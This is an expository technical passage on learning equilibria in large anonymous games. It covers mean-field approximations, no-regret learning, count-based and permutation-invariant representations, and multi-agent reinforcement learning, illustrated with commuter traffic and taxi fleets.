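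Babichenko (2013), in *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games*, shows that when there are two actions and each player has little influence on the others, a form of best-reply dynamics reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in at most c · N log N steps, where N is the number of players and c is a constant. After that, the share of time spent away from approximate equilibria is exponentially small in N. For 1,000 players, N log N is about 6,900. If a random player revises at each step, it takes about that many steps for everyone to get a turn. Aggregative games, such as the gravel market described earlier, have a similar bound. *Fast convergence of best-reply dynamics in aggregative games* (2018) proves that the number of steps is nearly proportional to N and that this can't be improved. Both results assume that a player who revises can tell which action is currently best,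 which Ana can't do from her own drives alone.

In an infinite population, the steps can shrink to nothing, so that the shares change continuously:

dx/dt = BR(x) − x.

On the two roads, the drivers now approach an even split without overshooting. A driver who revises about once per unit of time, on average, will see balanced traffic after 0.69 units even if everyone starts on the same road. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I*, show that the continuous dynamics converge to the set of equilibria in all potential games with a shared reward function. They also converge in *monotone* games if rewards are smooth. Write F(x) for the list of rewards from each action when the shares are x. A game is monotone if

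(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0

for all shares x and y, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. In other words, the actions that gain players tend to become less rewarding. Hadikhanloo (2017), in *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games*, describes this as an aversion to crowds. He proves that fictitious play converges in such games even if players have different sets of actions, provided that almost every player always has a single best response.

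In a monotone game, convergence is also fast. Hadikhanloo and colleagues show that the gap between the reward from the best action and the population's average reward falls at least as fast as e^(−t). This is because moving players to the best action narrows the gap, and the aversion to crowds never widens it.

### No-regret learning

We can also judge a learning rule by how well the player does, regardless of whether anyone reaches an equilibrium. A player's *regret* is how much more the player would have earned per round, on average, by always taking the single best action. Under a *no-regret* rule, this shrinks to zero or below, whatever the other players do. Some no-regret rules need only the player's own rewards. They typically take each action with a probability that rises with its estimated past rewards, and give more weight to rewards from rarely chosen actions because those rewards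 are observed less often.

Drivers who all switch between the two roads together have high regret. Ignoring exploration, each of them takes 30 minutes every day. A driver who always took the north road would find it almost empty half the time and would average 20 minutes, so the regret is 10 minutes per day. The commuters who used fictitious play in the last section also had regret. Ana would have saved about 4.5 minutes a day by sticking to either the bridge or the tunnel.

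The general guarantee for no-regret learning is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Take a random past round and look at the joint action in it. If nobody has any regret, this random joint action a satisfies

E[rᵢ(a)] ≥ E[rᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)]

for every player i and every action b. A probability distribution over joint actions with this property is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. It is as if a mediator drew a joint action and told each player what to do, and nobody could gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always choose b. A Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players randomise independently.

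Without independence, the outcome can be far from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors against random opponents, and everyone shows rock on the first day, paper on the second and scissors on the third, then repeats the cycle. Every match is a draw. A player who always showed rock would draw on the first day, lose on the second and win on the third, which is no better on average. The same is true of always showing paper or scissors, so nobody has any regret. But on a day when everyone shows rock, each player would do better to switch to paper.

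No-regret learning doesn't need a table of joint actions, whether or not the game is anonymous. *V-learning* extends the idea to games whose state changes over time, with a separate no-regret learner for each player. The number of rounds it needs depends on the largest number of actions that any one player has, not on the number of joint actions. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) extends this to players who guard against errors in their model of how the state changes. In the standard version of this problem, learning a coarse correlated equilibrium previously took a number of samples proportional to the number of joint actions, which is about 5 × 10^47 for a hundred players with three actions each. The new bound replaces that number with 3 and grows only logarithmically with the number of players, but halving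 the error takes 16 times as many samples instead of four times as many.

### What anonymity adds

Learners can therefore avoid the table of joint actions without anonymity. Anonymity is more useful for getting from a coarse correlated equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium. Wang notes that in general games with changing states, the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

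Take a very large population with a shared reward function F, and suppose that the game is *strongly monotone*. This means that there is some λ > 0 for which

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −λ · |x − y|²,

where |x − y|² is the sum of the squared differences between the shares. Let x* be the equilibrium shares and X the shares in a random past round. If no player has any regret, the average of F(X) · (X − x*) is at least zero, because players earned at least as much as they would have by sticking to any fixed actions, including actions in the proportions x*. On the other hand, x* is an equilibrium, so F(x*) · (X − x*) ≤ 0. Adding this to the inequality above, with x = X and y = x*, gives

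F(X) · (X − x*) ≤ −λ · |X − x*|².

The left side is at least zero on average, so X must equal x* in essentially every round. An uneven split between the two roads would leave some drivers with regret. The argument also holds approximately. If the drivers' average regret has fallen to six seconds, the number on the north road is typically between about 450 and 550. The argument fails for rock-paper-scissors, which is monotone but has λ = 0.

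*A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and He, 2025) also covers that case, with a finite number of players who see only their own noisy rewards. Each player assigns a probability to every action and shifts probability toward actions that seem to give higher rewards. The rule also pulls the probabilities slightly back toward equal. This pull acts like a small penalty for favouring one action, which makes any monotone game strongly monotone. It also keeps the players' strategies close together, even though they can't communicate and their rewards contain different noise. A stronger pull makes learning more stable but moves the outcome further from a true equilibrium.

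After T rounds, the expected gain from deviating is at most of the order of

N^(3/4)/√T + 1/N^(1/4),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The result requires a shared, Lipschitz and monotone reward function, but not a potential, and it allows equilibria in which players randomise. If each of the 1,000 drivers tosses a coin, for example, the number on either road usually stays within about 16 of 500, which changes the drive by about 20 seconds.

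The second term shrinks as the number of players grows, because a larger population is more predictable, but halving it takes 16 times as many players. The first term grows with the population, so keeping it constant with twice as many players takes about 2.8 times as many rounds. The stage-learning theorem would suggest faster learning, since its number of stages doesn't depend on the size of the population. But stage learning would leave these drivers going back and forth between the two roads.

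## Replacing counts with population averages

With a hundred players and ten actions, computing an exact count distribution takes about 390 trillion multiplications. The *mean-field approximation* avoids this work by treating the population as infinite. It replaces the random count vector with the expected share of players choosing each action, and uses the reward for those shares. Two sets of opponents with the same average can lead to different rewards, as in the coin-tossing example. But when many players choose independently, the shares vary little, so the average is often accurate enough.

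### How quickly the error shrinks

Suppose each opponent j takes the bridge with probability pⱼ, independently of the others, and let s be the share of the N − 1 opponents who do. Each opponent adds pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) to the variance of the count, which is never more than 1/4. Dividing the count by N − 1 divides its variance by (N − 1)², so

Var(s) ≤ (N − 1) · ¼ / (N − 1)² = 1/(4(N − 1)).

The standard deviation of the share is therefore at most 1/(2√(N − 1)). For N = 101 this bound is 0.05, so if half of the others are expected on the bridge, the actual share is usually between 45% and 55%.

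Let r(s) be the reward when the share is s, and let m be the expected share. If the reward is Lipschitz with constant L, then

|E[r(s)] − r(m)| ≤ L · E|s − m| ≤ L/(2√(N − 1)).

The second step holds because the average distance from the mean is never more than the standard deviation. With more than two actions, the same argument gives an upper bound of L/√(N − 1), if we measure the distance between two lists of shares as the square root of the sum of squared differences.

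If the reward is also smooth, the error is of order 1/N. We can expand it around m:

r(s) = r(m) + r′(m)(s − m) + ½ · r″(c)(s − m)²,

where c lies between s and m. The middle term is zero on average. If the second derivative r″ is never larger than M in size, the error is at most M/2 times the variance, or M/(8(N − 1)).

In the following examples, all the other drivers toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bridge. The last three columns show Ana's average drive over the bridge in minutes.

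| Time on the bridge | Using the expected share | Exact, 100 others | Exact, 10,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth: 10 + 40s² | 20 | 20.1 | 20.001 |
| Constant up to s = ½, then rising: 10 + 40 · max(0, s − ½) | 10 | 10.8 | 10.08 |
| Threshold: 10 if s ≤ ½, otherwise 30 | 10 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

With a hundred times as many drivers, the error becomes a hundred times smaller for the smooth reward and ten times smaller for the one with a kink. For the reward with a threshold, it grows from 9.2 minutes to 9.9. The expected share is just low enough to avoid a jam, but the bridge jams on almost half of all days. The average would work much better away from the threshold. If each of 10,000 drivers took the bridge with probability 0.6, there would practically always be a jam, as expected from the average.

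A reward can also be Lipschitz with a constant L that grows with the population. Yardim and colleagues give the example of a channel that is useful only when a single player uses it. They write its reward as a function of the share of players using it. The reward is constant up to 1/N, then falls linearly to zero at 2/N. This slope makes L proportional to N, so the error bound grows like √N.

### Mean-field equilibrium

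In an infinite population, no single player can change the shares. If everyone uses the same strategy p, the shares are exactly p. Let F(a, x) be the reward from action a when the shares are x, the same for every player. A *mean-field equilibrium* is a strategy p for which

F(a, p) ≥ F(b, p)

for every action a that p uses and every action b. So p has to be a best response to the population, and the population has to be the one that results when everyone uses p. Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Stationary Mean-field Games*, list these as two separate conditions, because their players also have changing states. A strategy then says what to do in each state, and it takes a further calculation to find out how many players end up in which state.

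The usual way to look for a mean-field equilibrium is a loop.

1. Guess a population distribution.
2. Find a best response to it while holding it fixed.
3. Work out the distribution that would result if everyone used that response, and return to step 2.

Without states, this is best-reply dynamics, so it can send drivers back and forth between two equally good roads forever. It converges if it is a *contraction*, which means that each step shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. Exact best responses make this difficult, because they switch to the other road as soon as it becomes slightly faster. *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that earlier proofs needed the best response to change gradually with the population, and that some simply assumed that it does.

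One way to achieve this is to have players choose each action with probability proportional to e^(reward/τ), where a larger τ makes them less sensitive to differences in reward. Suppose two roads each take 10 minutes plus 20 times the share of drivers on them. If a share x takes the north road, one pass through the loop changes it to

1/(1 + e^(40(x − ½)/τ)).

The slope of this function never exceeds 10/τ in absolute value, so the loop is a contraction if τ is above ten minutes. With τ = 20, if the whole population starts on the north road, the share there goes from 100% to 27%, 61%, 44% and 53%, and soon settles at 50%.

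The drawback is that players no longer choose the best action. Suppose the south road takes 20 minutes when empty instead of 10. In the true equilibrium, 75% of drivers go north and both roads take 25 minutes. With τ = 20, the loop settles with only 58% on the north road, which then takes about 22 minutes, while the south road takes 28. A smaller τ would reduce this error, but if τ is too small, the drivers start switching back and forth again.

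Subramanian and Mahajan instead change the strategy slowly and let the population distribution adjust quickly. Their method converges if, among other conditions, the population settles at a single distribution for each strategy and that distribution changes gradually with the strategy. The result may be only a local equilibrium, in which small changes to the strategy don't help but a large one might.

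To use a mean-field equilibrium in a finite game, all N players adopt the strategy p. Yardim and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are L-Lipschitz, no player can then gain more than

4L/√N + (4 + 2√2) · L/N

by deviating. The first term covers the random variation in the shares, which can affect the rewards from both staying and deviating. The second covers the player's own effect on the shares. If the loop stops early, at a strategy from which a player in the infinite population could still gain δ, then δ has to be added to the bound.

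With L = 1, the bound is useless for fewer than 28 players, because it exceeds the largest possible gain. It takes about 1,730 players to bring it below 0.1. The bound can also be much larger than what a player could actually gain. For 1,000 drivers on the two equally good roads, the bound is 2.7 minutes, but nobody can gain anything if they all toss a coin. For smooth rewards, the expansion above shows that the possible gain is of order 1/N.

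If rewards are continuous in the shares, at least one mean-field equilibrium exists. If rewards jump at a threshold, there may be none. Suppose drivers choose between a ring road that takes 25 minutes and a bridge that takes 10 minutes, or 30 if more than half of the other drivers use it. In an infinite population, every driver prefers the bridge when at most half take it and the ring road when more than half do, so no split is an equilibrium. A finite population still has an equilibrium. With 101 drivers, for example, each can take the bridge with probability 0.54. The bridge then takes 30 minutes about three-quarters of the time, so both routes average 25 minutes.

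### Averaging over neighbours

The best-known learning method with "mean field" in its name doesn't need an infinite population. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider players who each interact with a limited number of neighbours. They use a form of Q-learning, where Q is a player's estimate of the value of an action. If a player has n neighbours, who choose actions a₁, …, aₙ, the value of action a is assumed to be an average over pairs:

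(1/n) · Σⱼ Q(a, aⱼ).

Yang and colleagues replace this with Q(a, ā), where ā lists the share of neighbours choosing each action. They justify this step with an expansion like the one above. The first-order terms cancel because the neighbours' deviations from their average sum to zero.

For a single round, replacing counts with averages doesn't have to lose any information, because an average over pairs is linear in the shares of players choosing each action. A table with a separate entry for every possible ā can even represent rewards that aren't pairwise-additive, because it is a count table with the counts divided by n.

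In the toy example, nine players sit on a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges are joined, so everyone has four neighbours. Each player chooses up or down and receives −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many neighbours chose the same direction. The share of neighbours choosing up has five possible values, so a player's table has ten entries, five for each action. It would have 32 if it recorded each neighbour's choice separately. Suppose a player's current estimate of the reward for matching all four neighbours is 0.82, and the player now matches them and receives 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.82 + 0.1 · (2 − 0.82), or about 0.94.

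This table gives the actual shares, not their expected values. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction and notes that the number of players can be finite.

The convergence proof assumes that, in every round encountered in training, the Nash equilibrium is either the best possible outcome for every player or a saddle point, where no player gains by deviating alone or loses when the others deviate. This is a strong condition, and road traffic generally does not meet it, since drivers lose when others move onto their road. Yang and colleagues found that the algorithm could converge in practice without it.

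Their approach is still in use. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same average over pairs. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) includes one of their test problems, the Ising model from physics, in which players on a grid are rewarded for pointing the same way as their neighbours.

### When small deviations grow

If players' states change over time, a chance deviation in one round can affect the next. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, study how far this can push a finite population away from the mean-field prediction. Let L now be the largest factor by which one round can magnify a difference between two population distributions. If everyone follows a mean-field equilibrium for H rounds, a player can gain at most an amount of the order of

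H² · (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N)

by deviating. When L = 1, this becomes H³/√N. When L is above 1, it grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The researchers show that some games are this bad, even with Lipschitz rewards and movements. In their example, each player starts on the left or the right with equal probability. In the mean-field equilibrium, the population is evenly split in every second round. In a finite population, the initial split is off by at least about 1/√N with a probability of at least 10%, and the players' movements then magnify the imbalance roughly fivefold every two rounds. Among a million players, an imbalance of one in a thousand grows to the size of the whole population in about nine rounds. Everyone eventually ends up on the same side, and because the equilibrium strategy was designed for an even split, players lose reward in every later round. To avoid this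 for H rounds, the population has to be at least of order 2^H.

They find a similar problem when the game never ends and each round counts γ times as much as the one before. If the population's movements never magnify differences, the possible gain from deviating is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N). Otherwise, the gain may shrink only as N^(−log₂(1/γ)). With γ = 0.9, halving it can then take about 96 times as many players, instead of four times as many.

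*Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (Ocello, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that rewards and movements are Lipschitz, that the population settles down quickly if players respond to a fixed distribution, and that the loop that updates the population satisfies a condition much like a contraction. Its method then finds an ε-mean-field equilibrium with at most about 1/ε⁶ interactions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies this bound by about 64. The equilibrium is for an infinite population whose rewards include a term similar to τ above. The learner also needs a simulator that can show what would happen under any chosen population distribution, whereas Ana can't choose the traffic on her way to work.

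### Players who differ

So far, everyone has had the same reward function. When Yardim and He average rewards over players and permutations, they obtain a mean-field game that approximates the original one. For a fixed number of rounds, and if differences don't grow too quickly, its equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game with ε of order

1/√N + α + β.

Here β is the largest difference between a player's actual and averaged rewards, and α is the corresponding difference for movements between states. Adding players reduces only the first term, so a large population doesn't make up for large differences in taste, as with the earlier 2δ bound. There must also be no dominant players, meaning that each player's effect on any other is at most of order 1/N. Kalai's expert, whose computer everybody wants to match, violates this condition.

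If the averaged game is monotone and players' movements don't depend on the population, Yardim and He can learn an approximate equilibrium without a simulator for hypothetical populations. This takes about 1/ε⁶ plays of the actual game, whatever the number of players. They also tested a single shared strategy on 1,000 simulated taxis with different preferences for areas and different aversions to crowds. It did better than strategies that used each taxi's identity, and training was more than 95% faster than with a separate strategy for each taxi.

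A compromise is to sort the players into groups. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, give everyone in a group the same averaged rewards and then treat each group as an infinite population. Their bound on the average gain from deviating is the gain possible in the mean-field game itself plus two errors, one from the finite size of the groups and one from the differences within them. The members of a group don't have to be alike, but the second error grows with their differences.

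Large groups reduce the first error, and small groups of similar players reduce the second. Suppose there are N drivers in K equal groups, and rewards depend on the overall shares. With finitely many states and actions, the first error is of order √(K/N), because each group has N/K members. If the drivers' dislike of tunnels is spread evenly over some range, the differences within groups are proportional to 1/K. For some constants A and B, the total is then

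A · √(K/N) + B/K,

which is smallest when K is proportional to N^(1/3). Eight times as many drivers therefore justify twice as many groups. In very large populations only the differences matter, and Cont and Hu show that choosing the groups becomes closely related to *K-means clustering*, a standard way of sorting points into clusters around their averages.

The average gain can be small even when one player's gain is large. If Ben could save ten minutes by deviating and the other four commuters could save nothing, the average would be two minutes. A small average therefore doesn't guarantee an ε-Nash equilibrium with an equally small ε.

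### Observing only some of the players

A player may not be able to see the whole population. If Ana asks 100 randomly chosen drivers which road they took, her estimate of the share of drivers on each road has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, even in a city of a million drivers.

Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, use this idea for a coordinator who can observe only m of n identical local players at a time. The coordinator and local players all receive the same reward, which is the coordinator's part plus the average of the local players' parts. The coordinator learns a good response to the local strategy from samples of m players, then the local players learn a response to the coordinator, and the two steps repeat. Because the reward is shared, each sufficiently large improvement brings them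 closer to a point where neither side can gain much. With high probability, they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

Without sampling, the number of cases can be enormous even if the coordinator only counts identical players. With five local states and two local actions, the number grows as n^10, which is 10^30 for a thousand players. If m grows only with the logarithm of n, the amount of data needed grows as a power of that logarithm. But the guarantee is then fairly weak, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 14, and 1/√14 is about 0.27. The method also relies on the shared reward, so it doesn't apply to commuters who each want to get to work faster.

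### When exact counts are better

For a single round, the choice between counts and averages depends as much on the number of actions as on the number of players. The table compares the largest possible standard deviation of the share of players choosing an action with the number of multiplications needed to compute one player's exact count distribution.

| Players | Standard deviation of a share | 2 actions | 3 actions | 10 actions |
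|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 20 | 60 | 2,860 |
| 21 | 0.11 | 420 | 4,620 | 200 million |
| 101 | 0.05 | 10,100 | 515,100 | 4.3 × 10^14 |
| 1,001 | 0.016 | about 1 million | about 500 million | 2.9 × 10^24 |

With two or three actions, averages have little advantage over exact counts for fewer than about a thousand players, unless the calculation has to be repeated very often. With ten actions, exact counts are practical for up to about 20 or 30 players. If rewards are linear in the counts, the average is enough for any number of players. If rewards change at a threshold and the expected share of players choosing an action is close to that threshold, the calculation may need the count distribution even for a very large population.

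When there are too many counts to list, simulation is often better than using the average. Ana can draw a random action for each opponent, look up the reward for the resulting counts, and repeat this 10,000 times. For 99 opponents, this takes about a million random draws, however many actions there are. The estimated probability of a jam then has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Simulation also works for threshold rewards, if she knows the opponents' strategies and can calculate the reward for any counts.

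If Ana has to learn the rewards, a large count table is also impractical because she will never see most of its entries. She can instead fit a smooth function of the shares to the mornings she has seen and use it to estimate the reward for counts that have never occurred. She can evaluate this function at the expected shares or average it over the possible counts, using the exact count distribution for two or three roads and simulated counts for ten.

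## Games whose state changes over time

In the games so far, players have mostly faced the same choice in every round. But a player's options often depend on what happened earlier. For example, a taxi that has just driven to the airport can't pick up a passenger in the centre. In such games, each player has a *state*, such as a location, which changes from step to step.

In *Mean Field Equilibrium* (2020), Light and Weintraub call a game whose state changes over time an *anonymous stochastic game* if a player's reward and next state depend on the other players only through the share of them in each state. They trace the idea to work by Jovanovic and Rosenthal in 1988. In an extended version, rewards and next states can depend on the share of players in each combination of state and action. Traffic models require this version, because the delay on a bridge depends on how many of the drivers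 at the river choose to cross it.

Counting works as before, except that the counts now record how many players are in each state-action pair. With five states and two actions, there are ten pairs. Ten players can divide among these in C(19, 9) = 92,378 ways, compared with 10^10 lists that say which player is in which pair. One player's reward table needs an entry for each combination of that player's own pair and the other nine players' counts, which makes 10 · C(18, 9) = 486,200 entries. As with extra actions, extra states soon make even the counts unmanageable. With 20 states instead of five, there would be about 8.2 billion ways to divide the players.

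### When counts are not enough

In a one-step game with anonymous rewards, Ana can work out her reward for an action from how many players choose each action. In a longer game, her total reward also depends on what the others will do next, which may depend on who is where.

Suppose the morning has two steps. In the first, drivers who start at home take five minutes to reach the river, while anyone at the petrol station stays there to fill up. In the second, the drivers at the river choose between the bridge and the tunnel. As before, the bridge takes 10 minutes alone or 15 with one other car, and the tunnel takes 12 or 17. Ana starts at home, as does either Ben, who hates tunnels and always takes the bridge, or Dev, who always takes the tunnel. The other starts at the petrol station.

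| Who starts at home with Ana | Ana's time on the bridge | Ana's time in the tunnel | Her shortest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Dev | 10 | 17 | 15 |

Rewards and movements are anonymous in both steps, and the counts are the same in both rows. But Ana should take the tunnel if Ben is at home and the bridge if Dev is. If she sees only the counts and considers both cases equally likely, her best choice is the bridge, which takes 12.5 minutes on average. If she knew who was at home, her average would be 11 minutes.

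Ben's dislike of tunnels matters to Ana only because it affects what he does. She could ignore it if he acted exactly like Dev. But if the two had different habits, she would need to know who was where, even if their tastes were identical.

### A shared policy

Researchers usually call a strategy for a game with states a *policy*. Counts are enough for Ana under three conditions.

- Her reward depends only on her own state and action and on how many others are in each state-action pair.
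- Each player's next state depends only on that player's state and action and on the counts, with the same probabilities for all the other players.
- The other players share a policy, which chooses an action based on the player's own state and the number of players in each state.

To prove this for two steps, let s be a list of the others' states and s′ the same list in a different order. Chance affects each player independently. In the second step, players in the same state choose each action with the same probability because they share a policy. Reordering the states only reorders these probabilities, which doesn't change the distribution of action counts. Each of Ana's actions therefore has the same expected reward for s and s′. Her highest expected reward in the second step depends only on her own state z and the others' state counts x, so we can write it as V₂(z, x).

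In the first step, the state-action counts y again have the same distribution for s and s′. So do the next state counts x′, because movements don't depend on identity either. If Ana takes action a, her expected total reward is

Q₁(z, a, x) = E[r(z, a, y) + V₂(z′, x′)],

where z′ is her next state. Everything in the brackets has the same distribution for both lists, so the total depends only on z, a and x. Repeating the argument covers longer games. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for games of any length, also by adding one step at a time.

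In the example, Ben and Dev violate the third condition. Ana can solve this by treating them as different types, since players need to share a policy only with others of their type. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) does this for protests, where the intensity at a site depends on how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters arrive. As in one-step games, using types makes the list of counts longer. If the ten players from before form two types of five, the list grows from 92,378 counts to about four million.

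When the conditions hold and the others' policy stays the same, Ana effectively has a one-player problem. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel prove in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (2022) that a player who sees their own state and the population's state counts then faces a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Standard methods for a single learner then apply. This generally fails if the others' policies differ or if the player can't see the counts. For example, suppose the same driver will be at home with Ana again tomorrow. If her drive over the bridge takes 15 minutes today, she knows the driver is Ben. Past traffic then helps her predict tomorrow's, even though the counts haven't changed.

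It also fails if the others are still learning. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that researchers often treat other players as part of the environment during training, which is correct only if those players' policies don't change.

Sharing a policy can also reduce a team's reward. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) argues, by swapping two players, that interchangeable players with a common goal can all use the same optimal policy, but this isn't true if two of them can be in the same state. Suppose Ana and Eve are both at the river, and the team gets 1 if they take different roads and 0 otherwise. With separate policies they can get 1 every time. With a shared policy Ana is as likely as Eve to take any given road, so if they randomise independently, their expected reward is at most 1/2.

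### Planning for a team

Counts can also help find the best plan for a whole team. In a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, all players receive the same reward, but each must act only on their own observations. A player's policy is a tree that starts with an action and branches with each observation. With two actions, two possible observations and two steps, a policy specifies three actions, one for the first step and one for after each observation, so there are 2³ = 8 policies.

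Counting players shortens the reward table here too, but listing the plans is difficult. An earlier method by Braun and colleagues also used counts inside the plans. Each plan specifies how many players take each action now and, for every possible count of observations, how many take each action next. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, explain that this is counterproductive because adding players increases the number of possible observation counts, and the plan needs a separate choice for each one.

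The solution is to count how many players follow each policy. There are about 69 billion ways to assign eight policies to twelve named players, but only C(19, 7) = 50,388 possible sets of counts.

They illustrate the method with a standard problem in which two players face two doors, one hiding a tiger. Each player can listen or open either door, and hears the tiger on the left or right, sometimes wrongly. Over two steps, each player has 27 policies. The table also shows what their formulas give for a hundred players with the same actions and observations.

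| How to list the plans | 2 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| A policy for each named player | 729 | about 10^143 |
| Counts of actions and observations | 1,296 | about 4 × 10^378 |
| Number of players following each policy | 378 | about 6 × 10^26 |

The older way of counting is worse than not counting, but policy counting is much better, and the best counted plan has the same expected reward as the best plan for named players. Karabulut and Braun prove that the number of plans, the computation needed to evaluate one and the running time of their planning algorithm all grow only polynomially with the number of players. Their proof requires players of the same type to have the same actions and observations, and swapping them must not affect rewards, movements or the probabilities of observations. The number of types, actions, observations and steps must also stay the same as players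 are added.

The last condition is a serious limitation. If each player has p possible policies, the number of counted plans grows roughly as N^(p−1). With two actions and two observations, p is 8 for two steps, 128 for three and 32,768 for four, so a three-step problem has on the order of N^127 plans. The algorithm discards policies that are never better than the alternatives, which can shorten the list, but the researchers leave addressing the large exponent to future work. They also note that counting policies helps only if there are many players.

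### Learning from counts

For larger problems, one can learn a good policy from simulations of the game instead of searching for the best policy. *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* (Nguyen, Kumar and Lau, 2018) does this for up to 8,000 taxis in an Asian city. A taxi's state is which of 81 zones it is in. Every half hour for a day, the taxi either stays in its zone to look for passengers or moves to another. All taxis share a policy, which is trained to maximise the fleet's total profit.

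When all taxis share a policy, the simulator can track the number of taxis in each zone instead of following each taxi. For example, if 200 taxis are in a zone and each stays with probability 0.7, the simulator can draw the number that stay from a binomial distribution. It then draws how many of the rest go to each of the other zones.

The learner consists of two neural networks. One, the *actor*, chooses the taxis' actions. The other, the *critic*, estimates the fleet's future profit as

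Σ n(z, a) · f(z, a, o),

where n(z, a) is the number of taxis in zone z that take action a, and f is the estimated future profit of one such taxi, given what it observes, o. The obvious way to train the critic is to compare this sum with the fleet's total profit in the simulation. But then an overestimate in one zone can cancel out an underestimate in another. Nguyen and colleagues instead compared f with the expected profit of a taxi in each zone taking each action. On the problem with 8,000 taxis, the versions that trained the critic on totals didn't converge at all.

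The simulations also varied what each taxi could observe. With 8,000 taxis, a policy that used counts from a taxi's own zone and neighbouring zones earned 64% more than one that used no counts, and 20% more than one that used only the count in the taxi's own zone. The taxis with the most information also saw the demand in neighbouring zones, so some of this gain may not come from the counts. All these profits come from simulations based on a year of GPS data.

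*Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) compares counts with the mean action of a player's neighbours. The players work for an organisation and choose between helping themselves, helping the group and balancing the two. A player can't see what the others do, so it forms a belief about each of them and combines these beliefs into a distribution over the counts, using the dynamic program described earlier. The table shows the value of the policies that 100 players learned.

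| What the players used | Value |
|---|---|
| Counts | 11,910 |
| Mean action, everyone connected | 11,910 |
| Mean action, circle | 9,960 |
| Mean action, lattice | 9,450 |
| Mean action, star | 6,120 |
| Mean action, tree | 6,000 |

The losses come mostly from leaving players out of the mean, although He et al. attribute them to the mean-field approximation, which replaces counts with averages. The reward depends on what everyone does, but the mean covers only a player's neighbours. When everyone is connected, the mean covers all the players and works as well as the counts. The players who used means did, however, need about 43% fewer training episodes.

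*Reinforcement Learning In Many-Agent Settings Under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) presents a later version that can also replace the separate beliefs with a single estimate of how likely players in general are to choose each action. Its predictions become more accurate as the number of players grows.

### Neural networks that ignore order

A count table needs a finite list of states. If a state is an exact position on a map, two players are almost never in the same one, so counting the players in each state doesn't help. A neural network can take such states as input without its output depending on which player is in which state.

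*Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate* (2019) distinguishes two properties that such a network can have. A function is *permutation invariant* if reordering its inputs doesn't change its output, and *permutation equivariant* if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way. An estimate of the team's total reward should be invariant, but a network that outputs an action for every player should be equivariant. If Ben and Dev trade places, they should trade actions, and Ana's action should stay the same.

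A simple way to build an invariant network is to apply the same small network h to each player's state, add up the results, and feed the sum into a second network g:

value = g(Σⱼ h(sⱼ)).

The order of the players doesn't affect the sum. If the states are the three roads, h can produce the same lists of ones and zeros as in the earlier aggregative games, so the sum is a vector of counts. If the states are exact positions, h can learn which features matter, such as the distance to the bridge. A *set transformer*, the kind of network in *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers* (2022), can also compare players with one another before combining them, which helps if rewards depend on how close two cars are.

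An invariant network gives the same output whatever order the players are listed in. An ordinary network would have to learn this from examples, and ten players in different states can be listed in 3.6 million orders. *Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* (2020) shows that ignoring order loses no information about an action's value if the policy ignores order too. The value then depends on the players' states only through a summary that is the same for two lists exactly when one is a reordering of the other. For a finite list of states, the number of players in each state is such a summary.

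Like counts, these networks don't identify individual players. If Dev likes driving behind Ana, a network given only positions can't determine whether the car in front of him is hers. Adding each player's type to their state solves this.

### When only some players act

Most of these methods assume that every player acts at every step. In real traffic, some drivers are choosing a road while others are already on one or still asleep. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, points out that the mean action is undefined when some players are idle, because they have no action to include in the average.

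Yang argues that using each idle player's most recent action in the average causes an error that doesn't shrink as the population grows. If half of all drivers took the bridge at seven and are in their offices by eight, their most recent action is still "bridge", although the bridge may be empty. Counting waiting as an action would make the average defined, but it wouldn't show where the waiting players are.

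Yang instead uses the share of players in each state, which is defined whether or not anyone acts. If a share b of the players act in a step, the expected new shares are

b · (shares if everyone acted) + (1 − b) · (shares if nobody acted).

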